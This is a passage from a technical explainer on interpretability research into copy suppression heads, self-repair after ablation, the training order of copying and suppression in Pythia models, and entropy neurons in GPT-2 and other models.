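The information includes both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences. Let P be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the position of "Mary". Let T be 1 if the signal contains the repeated name, 0 if it contains an unrelated name and −1 if it contains "Mary". The logit difference was then roughly

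2.31·P + 0.99·T

with an average error of 7% of the original difference. Reversing both signals gave a measured difference of −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The larger weight on position is good evidence that these heads don't mainly lower the logit of "John" directly. To do that, a head would have to write something specific to that token. But with the right position and an unrelated name, the logit difference was still 2.45, compared with 3.55 originally.

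Because the model relies on repetition, an extra mention of the correct name can mislead it. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the errors.

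### Suppressed attention and suppressed logits

The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers add little to its logit. When a negative name mover attends strongly to "Mary", its OV circuit lowers the "Mary" logit, which the name movers have already raised.

Suppose a name mover adds 10 to a name's logit for each full unit of attention. With a weight of 0.4 on each name, it raises both logits by 4, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the S-inhibition heads shift the weights to 0.7 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the increases become 7 and 1. The logit of "John" is then lower than it would have been, although no component has subtracted from it. If a negative name mover then subtracts 4 from the logit of "Mary", that logit is still higher than the logit of "John", but by 2 instead of 6.

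Subtraction can counter a prediction from any earlier component and push a token's score below its starting point, whereas steering attention away from a token can reduce only the steered head's own contribution, and at most to zero. But steering attention away from "John" also increases attention to "Mary", because attention weights add up to one and much of the weight withheld from "John" goes to "Mary".

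The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because removing the S-inhibition heads raises the logit of "John". The logit rises because the name movers start copying "John", not because the heads had been subtracting from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrongly states that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit at the final position.

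L8H10 is both one of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found to reduce overconfidence on web text. The distinction is therefore between two effects, and the same head may have either one depending on the text.

Another GPT-2 Small head, L1H5, is a simple example of suppressed attention. In a shuffled list of words, "dog" attends to other animals and "red" to other colours, but no word attends to itself or to other copies of itself. If the list contains no related word, the attention goes to the start of the text.

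This pattern comes from the QK circuit. The attention score between tokens with vectors x and y depends mainly on the symmetric part of the head's QK matrix, and that part contributes

Σₖ λₖ · (pₖ · x) · (pₖ · y)

where the λₖ are its eigenvalues and the pₖ the corresponding directions. For a token attending to itself, x and y are the same, so every direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers the score. About half of the eigenvalues are negative. A related word can match x along the positive directions but differ along the negative ones, and so score higher than x itself. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues makes tokens attend more to themselves while largely preserving the groups of related words.

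L1H5 takes little information from positions that hold "dog", but this does not lower the logit of "dog". The head's effect on any logit depends on its OV circuit.

### Why the right answer loses some of its score

The negative name movers attend much as the name movers do but have the opposite effect on the logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices and repeated their copying test, the score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

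L10H7 suppresses a predicted token that already appears in the text, whether or not the prediction is right. Here L9H6 and L9H9 have raised the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. Because "Mary" also occurs earlier in the sentence, L10H7 lowers its logit, although the same behavior helps with "All's fair in love and".

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name movers cause this response. They replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with output from a sentence containing unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Their extra attention to "Mary" therefore comes almost entirely from the name movers.

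Suppression seems similarly indiscriminate when a prompt contradicts a fact that a model has learned. Some heads make the model more likely to give the learned fact instead of the false claim in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) concludes that these heads suppress copying in general rather than false claims specifically, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts.

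Wang and colleagues' removal experiments give some idea of how much the negative name movers reduce the logit difference in the name task. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and measured a logit difference of 3.27 without L10H7, 3.13 without L11H10 and 4.07 with both removed. Removing L11H10 therefore raised the logit difference by 0.80 when L10H7 was already removed.

L11H10's effect while L10H7 is still present is less certain, because the paper implies two different values for the intact circuit. The reported gap between the circuit and the full model gives about 3.10, while the table of removals gives 2.62. Removing L11H10 alone would raise the difference by 0.03 or 0.51, respectively. With either value, L11H10 subtracts more when L10H7 hasn't already suppressed the name.

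### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The later heads made up for most of the loss through self-repair.

Copy suppression explains part of this. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its logit. L10H7's contribution to the logit difference even became positive. A head can contribute positively without any copying, by lowering the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary".

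To measure each head's part in the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. The share of self-repair that component c explains is

(y_c − x_c) / sum over all later components i of (yᵢ − xᵢ)

For example, suppose the name movers contribute 3 to the logit difference, a negative head −1.5 and a backup head 0.1. After the name movers are removed, the negative head contributes −0.3 and the backup head 1. These contributions have risen by 1.2 and 0.9, so the negative head accounts for 57% of the repair, and the logit difference falls by 0.9 instead of 3.

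In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together explained 39% of the self-repair after the name mover heads were ablated. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, since the name movers largely control where the two heads attend. The figure applies only to this ablation on this task. It is also a share of a net total, so any component whose contribution fell would increase the others' shares.

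The backup heads also compensate when the name movers are ablated, but they do so by copying "Mary" rather than by suppressing it less. They contribute little while the name movers are working. To find the cause, McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate how a name mover's output for a name would affect a later head's attention to that name. They did this for the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The name movers' output generally makes negative heads attend more to the copied name and backup heads attend less. Ablating the name movers therefore both reduces suppression and increases copying.

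The backup heads behave in different ways. Wang and colleagues chose the eight with the largest effect after the name movers were removed, using an arbitrary threshold of 2%. Four of them closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while L11H2 favours "John".

The simplest version of copy suppression also predicts that the negative heads detect the name by responding to the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding direction of "Mary", because that part raises its logit. McDougall and colleagues found that this is only partly true.

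In one experiment, researchers added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the queries of the negative heads. The more of the "Mary" direction they added, the more these heads attended to "Mary", even when they added nothing else, so the direction does affect the heads' attention. But when they split L10H7's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" into separate contributions, the part of the name mover's output perpendicular to that direction contributed slightly more than the part along it, for both L9H6 and L9H9.

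The backup heads seem to depend on the direction even less. Removing it from the changes that reached their queries barely changed how most of them responded, and adding more of it didn't reliably reduce their attention to "Mary". Some other part of the name movers' output must distinguish the two cases, but the researchers didn't identify what it represents.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task is narrow, and removing all the name movers is a large intervention. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families with up to 7 billion parameters. They then measured

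self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was incomplete on average but varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit was higher after the ablation than before. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, there was no clear relationship between that effect and the change in the logit.

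Part of the repair came from LayerNorm and not from any later head or neuron. Replacing a useful head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the divisor after the ablation, and no other component changes, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

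If the original logit is 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 raises it by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

They estimate that LayerNorm accounts for "possibly 30%" of self-repair, but they measured LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's original direct effect, with each value capped between 0 and 100%. This equals its share of the total repair only if the repair is complete. They advise treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

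Some neurons in the MLP layers contribute to self-repair in much the same way as the negative heads. If an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but which neurons these were varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the final MLP layer ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

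It is unclear why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training had made GPT-2 robust to missing parts, but dropout can't be necessary, because the Pythia models were trained without it and also show self-repair. Rushing and Nanda consider another possibility, that the residual stream holds a rough guess and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. If one head failed to copy a name, a later head able to copy it would then do so. This would explain the backup heads fairly naturally, but it remains speculative.

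Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought this unlikely. They propose that a later component's response follows

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here λ is the size of the intervention on the earlier signal, "own" is a constant for the component, and γ is how strongly the component responds. The important claim is that this response exists before any ablation. A "counterweight" normally pushes against the earlier signal, so removing the signal also removes the push.

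Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components or directions across models from four families, and 68 of them followed the formula on a task about factual verdicts. In the GPT-2 Small name circuit, the formula held for seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, all of them counterweights, and failed for the other three. The formula fits copy suppression well, since a negative head subtracts more when the prediction is stronger, but it doesn't identify what in the residual stream a head responds to.

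Further training can also change how much self-repair a model shows. In preliminary experiments, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair after ablating L9H9 increased steadily as the model trained on the name task, until it changed abruptly. A measurement of self-repair therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

### How suppression distorts ablation studies

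Self-repair makes it difficult to judge a component's importance by removing it, because an ablation measures the effect of the removal together with every later reaction to it. Judging only by the 5% fall in the logit difference, the name movers would seem hardly to matter, although they write most of the answer in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda point out that if later components fully compensate for the loss of a head with a large direct effect, it is unclear whether to call that head important.

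Suppressing components are also easy to overlook, because removing them can improve a model's score on a narrow task. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their more complete circuit differed by 0.46. A researcher who judged circuits only by how closely they reproduced the model's score would have chosen the one without the negative heads.

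Testing a circuit under further ablations can expose such omissions. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and from the full model, the circuit lost much more of its performance because it had no backup heads. Even their more complete circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which they searched for combinations of heads whose removal would expose a difference. For some combinations, the circuit and the full model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

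Self-repair probably doesn't invalidate most searches for circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that such searches only need to decide which components belong, and that the most important ones usually have effects large enough to detect after partial repair. The risk of error is greater for components near the cut-off, especially if later components repair some of them more than others.

Researchers can reduce these errors by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of ablating it, since a large gap suggests that later components are responding to the ablation. Path patching can limit an intervention to the route under study, and holding LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed removes LayerNorm's contribution to the repair. When several heads do similar work, ablating them together also helps, because L10H7 and L11H10 can each hide part of the other's effect.

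## The order of learning: copying first, suppression later

Almost all the experiments described so far used fully trained models, in which copying heads and suppressing heads already work together. To find out which develops first, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin used them to follow the name task through the training of Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. They found that some heads were already copying the repeated name, which hurt the model's performance on the task, while the head that later suppresses that name was still almost inactive.

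### A period of preferring the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%. All three models started near 50%, fell well below it and later rose to nearly 100%. The lowest accuracy was 31.7% for the 160M model and 29.3% for the 410M model, both after 2,000 training steps, and 36.3% for the 1B model after 1,000 steps. Each Pythia training step covers 2.1 million tokens, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), so the 160M model reached its lowest accuracy after about 4 billion of its 300 billion training tokens.

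Over the same period, the 160M model's average loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. The two results are compatible because a tendency to repeat names could lower the loss on most text while raising it on sentences where the repeated name is wrong.

At the 160M low point, the model gave the repeated name a higher average probability (2.4%) than the correct name (1.2%), but both were unlikely. On 98.7% of prompts, the most likely next token was neither name.

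The dip recurs across training runs. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine more 160M models from PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia models retrained with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with low points ranging from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaging 27.7%. The dip also recurs with other wording. The 160M model preferred the correct name in only one of 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax. With two-token names, its accuracy was 7.5% at the low point and 93.3% at the end of training.

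### What the second mention contributes

Editing the prompt gives the simplest evidence about the cause. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name and tested the 160M model at its low point. Accuracy on 800 prompts rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. The logit of the repeated name fell by 0.68 and that of the correct name rose by 0.15, so the second mention had mainly been raising the score of the wrong answer. The edit doesn't show where in the model this effect arises.

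In the next experiment, they left the text unchanged and replaced what the model had computed at the second mention. They ran the model on a matching sentence, "Mary and John … Alice gave a drink to", took the residual stream at "Alice" in layers 3 to 5, and inserted it at the second "John" in the original run. In another version, they inserted random vectors of the same length. They also tried random vectors at other positions, with these effects on the logit difference at 160M:

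| Position and replacement | Change at the low point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", matching sentence | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second "John", random vectors | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John", random vectors | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary", random vectors | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Token after the first "John", random vectors | −0.82 | −4.45 |

The matched replacement raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20 at the low point, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. The information at the second mention therefore pushes the early model toward the wrong answer and the finished model toward the correct one. Random vectors had almost the same effect as those from "Alice", so the change comes from losing the original information, not from introducing another name. Disrupting the first "John" favored the correct answer at both stages, which is consistent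 with heads copying the name from there.

This experiment locates the harmful information but doesn't identify it. It may be a signal that marks the name as a repeat. *Detection Without Suppression*, an ICML workshop paper that seems to describe an earlier stage of this work, reports nearly the same reversal in its abstract (+0.94 and −4.13). It also reports the dip in 15 training runs from two model families. During the dip, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors) could tell with 99% accuracy whether the second name was a repeat, while accuracy on the task was 41%. But a probe on a randomly initialised model reached about 89%, so most of the probe's success didn't depend on anything the model had learned.

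Dahiya and Blondin then tested whether such a signal causes the error. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates repeated from non-repeated names and subtracted it at the second mention. Removing a signal that caused the error should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. The signal was therefore slightly helpful even at the low point.

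They also considered whether the model gives a name an extra boost when its two mentions match. Let z₁₁ be the logit of a name that appears in both positions, z₁₀ and z₀₁ its logit when it appears only in the first or only in the second, and z₀₀ its logit when it appears in neither. The extra boost is then

z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

Two mentions together raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. The difference was −1.05 at 160M, −0.80 at 410M and −0.34 at 1B. The early model seems to favour "John" because it has two mentions to copy from, and not because it responds specially to the repetition.

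### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output, one at a time, at the low point. They kept a head if replacing its output raised the correct name's probability and increased that name's lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. This left 21 of 144 heads at 160M, 17 of 384 at 410M and 22 of 128 at 1B.

They then replaced these heads' outputs at the final position with their average outputs over control prompts, in which no name is repeated. Output from a single prompt would carry a particular name, which could compete with "John" and make the replacement seem helpful for the wrong reason. Averaging over many names largely avoids this. On prompts with new names and templates, the logit difference rose by 0.80 at 160M, 0.29 at 410M and 0.38 at 1B. In a 160M model they trained separately, it rose by 0.18.

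They had chosen the heads for this kind of effect, so some benefit on new prompts was expected. They therefore compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. On a separate group of prompts, replacing the chosen heads in the released 160M model raised the logit difference by 1.09, while none of the 200 sets raised it by more than 0.06. The gap was much smaller in the separately trained model, where the chosen heads scored 0.319 and the best matched set scored 0.316.

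Replacing a head's whole output shows that the output was harmful but not that the head was copying a name. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the chosen heads' value vectors at the first mention (the information the heads read from it) with vectors from a sentence that had a different name in that position. The text, the second mention and the heads' attention stayed the same. At 160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The changes were smaller at 410M (−0.73 and +0.75) and 1B (−0.36 and +0.42). These heads therefore carry the name's identity from its first mention to the output, which is much stronger evidence of copying than the replacement experiment.

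The same heads don't remain harmful. When Dahiya and Blondin repeated the control-mean replacement at later checkpoints, it helped much less and no longer did so consistently. In the released 160M model, the heads as a group eventually became helpful. Part of the recovery must therefore come from changes in what these heads contribute, in addition to any new suppression.

L4H6 was one of the five heads that wrote the repeated name most strongly at the 160M low point. Tigges and colleagues identify a head with the same number in Pythia 160M as a name mover from about 4 billion tokens onwards, roughly when the low point occurs. Some of the harmful heads may therefore be early name movers that other heads don't yet steer towards the right name.

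### When the suppressing head becomes active

Dahiya and Blondin then took the most important suppressing head in each finished model (L8H9 at 160M, L12H12 at 410M and L11H0 at 1B) and examined the same head at earlier checkpoints. They measured its attention from the final position to the second mention of the repeated name, and how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding direction. For L8H9 the results were:

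| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Direct output projection |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the head went from almost ignoring the second mention to giving it most of its attention, and accuracy began to recover. But the head's output was still weak at step 3,000, when attention had reached 91% of its final value and the projection only 22%. Dividing the projection by the attention gives about −1.6 at step 3,000, −6.6 at step 5,000 and −6.7 at the end. This ratio is rough because the head also reads from other positions, but it suggests that the head learned where to attend before it learned to suppress strongly.

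The 410M head followed a similar course. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, its attention rose from 0.062 to 0.722, while its projection went only from −0.005 to −0.246. By the end of training, the projection was −2.10. The 1B head was measured only at the low point and at the end of training, when its attention was 0.014 and 0.527 respectively. The released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so we can't tell how abruptly or in exactly what order the changes happened.

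The separately trained 160M model has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, which allows a closer comparison. Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to its copying heads and to a set of 15 suppressing heads. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in this comparison, and accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. The suppressing heads first made a reliable positive contribution at step 6,000. This is the clearest evidence for the order, since the difference in timing can't come from using different tests for the two kinds of head.

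### Transplanting the finished head into the early model

Attention and output describe what a head does, but they don't show whether its development could cause the recovery. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin copied the query, key, value and output weights of the finished suppressing head into the same head at the low point. They left every other weight unchanged and ran the early model normally, so the transplanted head had to work with the early model's own internal vectors. The share of the gap that the transplant closed is

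(logit difference with transplant − low point) / (end of training − low point)

| Model | Low point | With transplant | End of training | Share of gap closed | Accuracy with transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 81% |

One head's later weights were therefore enough to reverse the early model's average preference at all three sizes. The early models must already have been producing most of the information the head needs, but they lacked a head that could use it.

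Two other experiments make simpler explanations unlikely. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so adding later weights isn't generally enough. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised the 160M logit difference only from −0.75 to −0.54, so the early head isn't just a weak version of the finished one.

The rest of the gap depends on other heads. At 410M, Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name, which raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. In the finished models, replacing the suppressing head's output with its average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, in order of model size, but accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%. The finished models can usually choose the right name without this head, though by a smaller margin.

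The transplant doesn't show how the head improves the answer. In GPT-2 Small, the S-inhibition heads also attend from the final position to the second mention, but they work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. *Detection Without Suppression* calls the late-developing heads "S-inhibition heads" and reports that they contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. The later paper's direct projections show that the selected heads do push against the repeated name, but the transplant measures their total effect, including anything they do through later heads. The 410M head has the weakest projection of the three and closes the largest share of the gap, so some of its effect may well come from changing where later heads attend.

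It is also uncertain whether these heads perform copy suppression in the full sense. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output from a sentence without a repeated name. In the fully trained 160M model, this reduced the head's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68, but none of the effect passed directly from the first MLP layer to the head. The head therefore responds partly to information about the repetition that other components have processed. That information could be a prediction of the name or a signal that the name occurred earlier. A more direct test would remove the copying heads' output and measure whether the suppressing head still attended to the name, as McDougall and colleagues did with the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

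### Other models and other tasks

The closest replication of the order comes from two GPT-2 Small models that Stanford researchers trained independently. At step 1,500, both preferred the repeated name, with logit differences of −1.48 and −1.74. Replacing the output of the head that would later suppress the name in each model then changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin established the copying mechanism in Pythia but not in these models.

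Results from larger Pythia models show that the repeated name misleads the model early in training, but the experiments didn't trace a suppressing head. Replacing the internal state at the second mention raised the logit difference early in training by 0.84 at 6.9B and 0.43 at 12B, and lowered it by about 4 in both models at the end. At 2.8B, changing the second name in the text raised it by 0.46 early and lowered it by 4.08 at the end. The effect also reverses in OLMo-1B, from another model family, though the early increase is only 0.045, compared with a decrease of 5.14 at the end.

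The greater-than task is even weaker evidence. A model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23, and the score is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Replacing the internal state at "23" with the state from a sentence with another year raised the score by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.32 in the three main Pythia models at step 1,000, but lowered it by about 0.7 in each by the end of training. The information at the starting year therefore changes from harmful to helpful, but the experiment doesn't identify any heads that copy or suppress years. The 410M model was also above chance at step 1,000, with 55% accuracy.

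A factual recall task comes closer to testing suppression. The prompts state the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first capital again, so the second is a recent but wrong candidate. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000 and then rose to 92%. An attention head that lowers the wrong capital's score in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. Subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal.

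The full account, in which copying first causes errors and suppression develops later, therefore applies to one structured task in three models with at most a billion parameters. The GPT-2 and factual recall results suggest that suppressing heads may often develop late, but don't show that earlier copying caused the errors in those cases.

### Reproducing the dip in small models

Dahiya and Blondin also trained small models from scratch to see how the training data affect the dip. They replaced a fixed share of ordinary text sequences with sentences from the name task and tested the models on names that hadn't appeared in those sentences.

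| Share of task sentences | Lowest accuracy during the dip | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | task never learned | 28% |
| 5% | 46% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% | 91% |
| 30% | no dip | 76% |

With 30% task sentences, the model reached 100% on names from its training sentences but did worse on new names. The dip disappears when examples are common enough, so it is not a necessary stage in learning the task.

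A simpler experiment used sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the correct output was the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same and the correct output was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these rarer examples fell below chance and then recovered. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a dip. But copying here only means outputting the last symbol, and the experiment didn't test whether the models used attention heads like those in Pythia.

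Two models trained only on ordinary web text also came to prefer the repeated name, and the average logit difference fell to about −0.26 in both. One ended at +0.14 after 200,000 steps and the other at −0.23 after 105,000, so neither recovered as strongly as Pythia. Ordinary text can produce the harmful preference, but these runs don't show that it also produces the later suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once the model is copying too much, or the training data may favour copying for some other reason. Researchers would have to change when copying develops and measure whether the timing of suppression also changes to distinguish these explanations.

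### Other studies of training checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B and found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy suppression heads on the same timescale. The suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin traced in the 160M model became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000, or about 4 to 6 billion tokens. This falls within the range Tigges and colleagues report, so their results are compatible with copying coming slightly earlier.

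Their method is also poorly suited to the period of the dip. At each checkpoint they scored only the heads in the task's circuit, and they note that circuits found while performance is poor are generally not meaningful. Their test for copy suppression in the name circuit is weak because it required only a score above 10% on the ablation measure from McDougall and colleagues, on which L10H7 scored 76.9%.

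Once the name circuit had formed, its overall method stayed much the same. At the checkpoints Tigges and colleagues tested, name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The individual heads changed more. For example, L4H6 in the 160M model abruptly stopped acting as a name mover at about 30 billion tokens.

Such changes limit what researchers can learn by tracing a head backward from the finished model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified induction heads separately at each checkpoint of three models with about a billion parameters, and found that the set present when induction first formed overlapped the final set by only about a third. Some of the strongest early heads later lost the behaviour entirely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar change in Pythia 1B,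 where the main head carrying number information for subject-verb agreement shifts from L15H7 to L13H7. A search that starts from the finished model would therefore miss a suppressing head that appeared early and later disappeared. The low accuracy during the dip suggests that any such head was too weak to correct the preference, but it doesn't rule one out.

There is less precise evidence about when models learn entropy neurons, which flatten or sharpen the whole distribution. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. From the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest weights in each model, it selected the ten that least changed the logits relative to one another. The selected neurons were largely the same before and after the further training, so they were already present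 by the end of pretraining. The comparison doesn't show whether they appeared before or after the heads that suppress particular tokens.

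## Neurons that lower confidence across all tokens

Attention head L10H7 improves GPT-2 Small's calibration by lowering the logits of particular repeated tokens. The model's last MLP layer contains entropy neurons, which reduce confidence by shrinking all the logits together. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons shrink the logits and looked for them in five model families.

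A neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, from the vector at the current position. It multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Only LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the last layer, so the output vector of an important neuron in that layer should point towards or away from some tokens' unembedding directions.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied neurons with large weights in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Yet L23.945 (neuron 945 of layer 23), which had the 15th largest weights in the model, changed the logits relative to one another less than any other neuron. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the entropy of the output rose sharply while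 the rank of the correct token barely changed.

### How LayerNorm shrinks the logits

The explanation is in the last step before the unembedding. For a vector x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here m is the average of the vector's entries, Var(x) is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β are learned and are the same for every text, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The divisor grows with the length of the vector, so a neuron that lengthens the residual stream makes everything else in it smaller after the division.

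Suppose a neuron's output adds nothing directly to any logit and is perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream. If the output is *a* times as long as the rest, the final LayerNorm's divisor grows by a factor of √(1 + *a*²), and the logits shrink by the same factor. An output one tenth as long as the rest shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, and halving them requires an output 1.7 times as long. This may be why entropy neurons in GPT-2 have such large weights.

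A smaller output is enough if the stream already points partly in the same direction. If c is the cosine similarity between the output and the stream, the divisor grows by √(1 + 2ac + a²). When c is negative, a small output shortens the stream and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the previous layer, L22.2882, that writes in nearly the opposite direction to L23.945 (cosine −0.89). Raising the activation of L22.2882 reduced the divisor and the entropy.

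In the earlier three-word example, halving all the logits keeps "love" in first place, because dividing them by the same positive number preserves their order, while lowering only "love" by 2 puts "war" first. The two changes also affect the loss differently:

| Word that comes next | Change in loss, all logits halved | Change in loss, "love" lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| love | +0.26 | +1.06 |
| war | −0.24 | −0.94 |
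| peace | −1.24 | −0.94 |

Halving the logits raises the loss only slightly when the model is right, and lowers it most when the model gave the next word a very low probability. This is useful when the model is too confident but there is no evidence against "love" in particular. If there is such evidence, lowering only the logit for "love" is better, because halving all the logits can't put "war" first.

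In a real model, two tokens with nearly equal scores could swap ranks. LayerNorm adds its bias β after the division, so β's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink with the rest.

### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, yet a neuron can write a long vector with almost no effect on them. Stolfo and colleagues examined the matrix with a singular value decomposition. The decomposition finds 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the logits respond to movement in that direction. The values fall abruptly to almost zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits, which Stolfo and colleagues call the effective null space.

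For a neuron with output vector w, they calculated the share of its length that lies in this space:

ρ = length of the part of w in the null space / length of w

With 12 of the 768 directions counted as null space, a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.125. The six entropy neurons studied in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into this null space.

They then tested whether these neurons act through LayerNorm. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the average absolute change in loss, which they call the total effect. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, and called the remaining change the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is

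1 − direct effect / total effect

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.05 on average, but by only 0.01 when the divisor is fixed, then 80% of the neuron's effect goes through the divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total effect didn't differ significantly from the direct effect, which is the effect with the divisor fixed. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller. The test uses absolute changes in loss, so it measures how much of a neuron's effect goes through the divisor but not whether the neuron helps.

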